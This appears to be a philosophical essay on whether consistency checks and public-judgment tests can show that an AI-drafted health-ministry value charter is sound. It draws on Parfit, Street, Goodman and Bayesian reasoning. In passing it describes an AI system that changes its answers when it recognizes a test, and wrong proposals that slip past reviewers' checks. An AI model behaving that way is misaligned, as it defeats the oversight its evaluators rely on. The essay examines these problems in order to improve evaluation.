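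A consistency check might catch Parfit's man, because he cares about pain in the normal way once Tuesday arrives. On Sunday he would pay to move an operation to Tuesday, and then on Tuesday pay to move it away. The philosopher Sharon Street considered a version of the man who remains indifferent on the day itself. *Against a Defense of Future Tuesday Indifference* (2009) explains her argument that this man isn't so obviously irrational. He may be like a Buddhist monk who feels the heat of burning coals without really suffering.

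*Against a Defense of Future Tuesday Indifference* replies by removing the detachment. The man now chooses between intense suffering on a Tuesday he will believe is a Wednesday and moderate suffering on a real Wednesday. If he is indifferent to suffering on Tuesdays, he chooses the intense suffering. That seems irrational, but the judgment rests on intuition, because his choices don't contradict one another.

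It is hard to explain what makes a distinction arbitrary. Parfit (1984), in *Rationality and Time*, describes Proximus, who knows the facts and thinks clearly but would rather have a much worse pain later than a mild one soon. The best objection to Proximus is that a pain is no less painful for being further in the future. Parfit points out that the same argument counts against ordinary self-interest, since a pain is no less painful for being someone else's.

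The same argument is probably the best one against the citizens-only charter, because a foreigner's illness is no less bad than a citizen's. But it assumes that only the badness of an illness matters, and people don't apply that standard everywhere. In another of Parfit's examples, a patient wakes up in hospital with no memory of the previous day. Either he had ten hours of agony yesterday, or he will have one hour later today. Most people in his position would hope they had already had the ten hours, and most wouldn't call that irrational. People therefore accept some distinctions based on time and reject others, and consistency alone doesn't determine which are acceptable.

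Gibbard's coherent Caligula, from a 1999 article on Christine Korsgaard's lectures, is a sadist whose beliefs and aims fit together perfectly. *Constructivism and the Problem of Normative Indeterminacy* cites him as an objection to any theory that derives a person's reasons from that person's judgments. If Caligula judges that he has reason to torture people for fun, such a theory seems to imply that he does. Street holds such a theory and accepts the implication. She calls people like Caligula and the Tuesday man "ideally coherent eccentrics". She and her critics can agree that the eccentrics' values are consistent, but they disagree about whether the eccentrics are mistaken.

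### Agreement on every tested case

Reviewers would reject all of these characters' value systems if they also compared the characters' verdicts with ordinary moral judgments. A less strange error might pass that comparison too.

Suppose one charter counts the life-years of everyone who will ever live, and another counts only those of people alive today. Reviewers test both on 300 cases about current patients, and the results match the public's judgment every time. A ministry must then choose between a heart drug that would add 1,000 life-years for current patients and a gene therapy that would add 400 for current patients and 5,000 for their descendants. It would choose the gene therapy under the first charter and the drug under the second.

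If the 300 cases were a random sample, perfect agreement would let the reviewers say with 95% confidence that a charter disagrees with the public in fewer than 1% of such cases. This result covers only the kind of case they sampled. The comparison requires cases on which the public has firm judgments, but the ministry needs a superhuman proposal mainly for cases where the public lacks them.

The philosopher Nelson Goodman devised a puzzle with the same structure. A stone is "grue" if someone has observed it and it is green, or if nobody has observed it and it is blue. Every emerald anyone has seen is both green and grue, so the evidence fits "all emeralds are green" and "all emeralds are grue" equally well. But the first claim implies that the emeralds still in the ground are green, and the second implies that they are blue.

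*Gruesome Counterfactuals* examines one possible solution to the puzzle. If nobody had observed a particular emerald, it would still have been green, but it wouldn't have been grue. Reviewers of the charter could similarly ask whether the system would have given the same verdict outside a test, and look for evidence by mixing test cases with real ones. This may catch a system that changes its answers when it recognizes a test, but it can't distinguish between the two charters above, because neither mentions testing.

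Preferring the simpler charter doesn't help much either, since "everyone who will ever live" and "everyone alive today" are about equally simple. The reviewers' best chance of catching the error is to read the principles. If the charter openly counts only people alive today, the minister can see that and ask why. But she then has to judge whether the reason is good, and the 300 cases can't help her do that.

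### What checks with moral content catch, and their price

Ajayi and colleagues argue that trusting someone requires confidence that their values are reasonable as well as coherent. By "reasonable" they mean within the range that a society with many moral outlooks can accept. A check with moral content tests a small part of this. Because it holds some moral judgment fixed, it can catch a change of values that violates that judgment but passes formal checks.

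The table shows which checks would catch three wrong charters, assuming that each charter really is wrong.

| Error in the charter | Search for cycles | Ladder from worse to better care | Matched patients of different nationality | 300 public judgments about current patients |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reverses every preference | Passes | Fails | Passes | Fails |
| Counts only citizens | Passes | Passes | Fails | Depends on the public |
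| Counts only people alive today | Passes | Passes | Passes | Passes |

The citizens-only charter passes the ladder as long as some of the care goes to citizens, and it passes the nationality test too if the reviewers let the system list nationality as relevant. To catch the last charter, the reviewers would need a test that assumes future people count.

Each check therefore catches only errors that conflict with what the reviewers already believe, and those beliefs are sometimes wrong. Suppose the reviewers hold ten moral judgments fixed, each with an independent 95% chance of being correct. The chance that all ten are correct is $0.95^{10}$, or about 60%, so a perfect charter would fail at least one check about 40% of the time, whereas a sound formal check would never reject it.

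This drawback is greatest for a charter that corrects a common moral mistake, because the charter will fail whenever the reviewers' fixed judgments include that mistake.

### How much a pass should change the reviewers' minds

Let $g$ be the probability that a proposal is good before anyone tests it, $a$ the chance that a good proposal passes, and $f$ the chance that a wrong one passes. By Bayes' rule, the probability that a proposal is good after it passes is

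$$\frac{g\,a}{g\,a + (1-g)\,f}$$

Suppose one proposal in five is good and that a good one passes 90% of the time, since false alarms and careless slips will sink a few. The result then depends on how often wrong proposals pass:

| Chance that a wrong proposal passes | Probability that a proposal is good after a pass |
|---|---|
| 1% | 96% |
| 10% | 69% |
| 30% | 43% |
| 60% | 27% |
| 90% | 20% |

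If wrong proposals pass 30% of the time, a pass raises the probability that a proposal is good from 20% to 43%. If they pass 90% of the time, as often as good ones do, the probability stays at 20% whether the proposal passes or fails.

As a drafting system becomes more capable, a larger share of its wrong proposals can pass the checks. Suppose 30% of its wrong proposals are coherent and pass 90% of the time, while the other 70% are incoherent and pass 5% of the time. About 30% of all wrong proposals then pass. A better system produces fewer incoherent proposals, and once all its wrong proposals are coherent, 90% of them pass. This can happen even if no developer trains the system on the checks, so it is a separate problem from Goodhart's law.

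Adding more formal checks helps less than it seems to. Suppose that out of 100 proposals, 20 are good, 24 are coherent but wrong, and 56 are muddled. If each of four checks passed 90% of good proposals and 30% of wrong ones, a reviewer who treated the results as independent would calculate that passing all four raises the probability that a proposal is good from 20% to 95%. But coherent wrong proposals tend to pass all four. Even if the checks removed every muddled proposal and nothing else, only 20 of the remaining 44, or 45%, would be good. More formal checks could not raise that share as long as good proposals and coherent wrong ones pass equally often.

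Checks with moral content can go beyond that limit. Suppose the ten fixed judgments let through 60% of the good proposals and 20% of the coherent wrong ones. About 12 good proposals and 5 wrong ones would remain, so the probability that a remaining proposal is good would rise to 71%. But the reviewers would also have rejected 8 of the 20 good proposals.

All these rates are invented, and nobody knows the real ones. Reviewers could roughly estimate how often wrong proposals pass by asking people to write deliberately bad charters and running the checks on them. The estimate would cover only the kinds of bad charter that people think of writing.

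### Whether coherent mistakes take effort

FutureSearch has a good argument that coherent mistakes should be rare in forecasting. Forecasts that are consistent but wrong have to describe a world other than the real one. FutureSearch argues that producing such a set takes effort, because each forecast must be defensible by itself while all of them are wrong in a coordinated direction.

A single wrong premise can make many of a value proposal's verdicts wrong without making them inconsistent. If the drafting system gives foreigners a weight of 0 instead of 1, thousands of verdicts change but still agree with one another. Similarly, if a forecaster thinks an army is twice its real size, all her forecasts about the war will be off in the same direction. However, news from the war will keep conflicting with her belief about the army, while no news conflicts with a weight of 0.

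An AI system wouldn't have to invent a coherent but wrong morality from scratch, because people have already developed some. Caste systems and aristocracies had detailed codes of conduct, with exceptions and justifications that supported one another, and language models train on descriptions and defences of these codes.

Consistency checks are still somewhat useful for finding scattered errors. If a charter made unrelated mistakes about kidney disease, hospices and vaccines, at least one of those verdicts would probably contradict its principles or another verdict. Passing is therefore better evidence that the charter has few unrelated mistakes than that its basic premises are right.

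Another reply is that a system clever enough to write a national charter would be too clever to hold absurd values. This conflicts with the orthogonality thesis, which holds that almost any level of intelligence can go with almost any final goal. Bostrom has illustrated the thesis with Parfit's imagined man who doesn't care about pain he will feel on future Tuesdays. *The Orthogonality Thesis is Not Obviously True* accepts that the thesis may be correct but argues that it isn't obvious.

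If intelligence does lead to better values, reviewers should start with a higher probability that a capable system's proposal is good, perhaps 50% instead of 20%. But if wrong proposals still passed as often as good ones, a pass would leave the probability at 50%. The added trust would come from the system's intelligence, not from the checks. The evidence on language models is also discouraging, since Mazeika and colleagues found unequal valuations of human lives in models whose preferences were highly coherent.

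### Agreement between witnesses

Coherence is sometimes strong evidence of truth, and philosophers who study knowledge have worked out when. Suppose there are ten suspects, each equally likely to be guilty. A witness names the right one 30% of the time, and otherwise picks one of the nine innocent suspects at random. If two such witnesses independently name the same person, the probability that this person is guilty is

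$$\frac{0.1 \times 0.3^2}{0.1 \times 0.3^2 + 0.9 \times (0.7/9)^2} \approx 0.62$$

Two unreliable witnesses who agree are therefore more likely right than wrong. With three, the probability is about 86%.

This depends on the witnesses being better than chance and independent of each other. If they only guess, each is right 10% of the time, and agreement leaves the probability at 10%. If the second witness always copies the first, the probability stays at 30%, the same as with the first witness alone. If the second copies 80% of the time, it rises only to 31%.

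In the early 2000s, the philosophers Luc Bovens, Stephan Hartmann and Erik Olsson showed that coherence is an imperfect guide to truth even when the sources are independent and individually credible. No measure of coherence guarantees that, other things being equal, the more coherent of two sets of reports is more likely to be true.

The charter's verdicts aren't independent, because one model with one training history produced them all. The fit among several hundred verdicts is therefore more like one witness giving a consistent account than several hundred witnesses agreeing. Asking for each verdict in a new session doesn't make them independent, because the same model still produces them.

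The credibility of the system's individual verdicts is also in doubt. Reviewers would need some reason to think its verdict on a hard case is better than a guess. They may have one for cases that resemble those where the system has agreed with careful people, but that reason weakens as cases become less familiar.

### If there is no standard outside a coherent standpoint

Constructivists in ethics would question the phrase "coherent but wrong". Guardo's *Constructivism, Intersubjectivity, Provability, and Triviality* quotes Street as holding that something is a reason for a person when the judgment that it is a reason "withstands scrutiny" from the standpoint of that person's other judgments about reasons. On this view, there is no further moral truth for a fully coherent person to miss.

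Under constructivism, people can still be wrong about their own reasons, but only by misjudging what follows from their own values and the facts. Mitchell (2023), in *The Better Angels of Our Nature*, counts the possibility of error as a strength of the theory. In one of Street's examples, a woman judges that she must get to Rome immediately but doesn't know that flying is the only way to get there in time. She has a reason to get on a plane, whether or not she realizes it.

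This definition makes it crucial whose values they are. *Applications in Metaethics* (2013), a handout for a philosophy seminar, points out that the inference fails when one person judges for another. If Anna judges that Ben must get to Rome, it doesn't follow that Ben has any reason to get on a plane. Similarly, the drafting system's judgment that the ministry ought to fund something doesn't give the ministry a reason to fund it, however well that judgment fits the system's other judgments.

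For a constructivist, the citizens-only charter is wrong for a particular public if it conflicts with what that public's own values imply, given the facts. Caligula's charter would fail for the same reason. Comparing the system's answers with one another doesn't test for this conflict. Mitchell defends Street's theory and thinks it can fully answer the objection from coherent villains, but the minister doesn't need that settled, because the public has no reason to adopt Caligula's standards even if he makes no mistake by them.

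Testing a charter against the public's values again requires moral assumptions. In another of Street's examples, a woman judges that she has conclusive reason to eat a bowl of chili and also to live a long life, but the chili contains peanuts, to which she is fatally allergic. Street gives priority to the deeper judgment, the one the woman holds more strongly and that is closer to the centre of her values. *Applications in Metaethics* objects that this priority is itself a substantive assumption about what people ought to do. Reviewers would face the same problem if the public believed both that the ministry should put citizens first and that suffering matters equally whoever feels it. They would have to decide which belief is deeper and whether the deeper one should take priority.

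Sometimes neither of two conflicting beliefs is deeper than the other. *Constructivism and the Problem of Normative Indeterminacy* imagines someone who judges, with equal conviction, that she ought to choose soup over salad and that she ought to choose salad over soup. Street's theory treats such conflicting judgments as no judgments at all. She then seems to have no reason to choose either dish, though both are nice and filling, which the paper finds very implausible. If a public were equally torn between two programmes, the theory might likewise give the ministry no reason to fund either, even though both would save lives.

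Some people who reject moral truth still value coherence, either for its own sake or because it protects them from money pumps. *Why should ethical anti-realists do ethics?* finds both reasons unsatisfying, since people could do whatever seems best in each case. A ministry has a better reason to value coherence, because it needs rules it can follow, but this reason doesn't help the minister choose between coherent charters.

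Korsgaard's version of constructivism would make formal checks much more powerful. Following Kant, she holds that anyone who acts for reasons is committed to certain moral principles, whatever else they value. If she is right, Caligula's values contain a hidden inconsistency that a check based on her argument could expose. The usual tests of transitivity, budgets and betting odds would still miss it, because his values satisfy all of them. Reviewers would also have to accept her argument, and Street, among others, denies that any substantive moral conclusion follows from merely having values.
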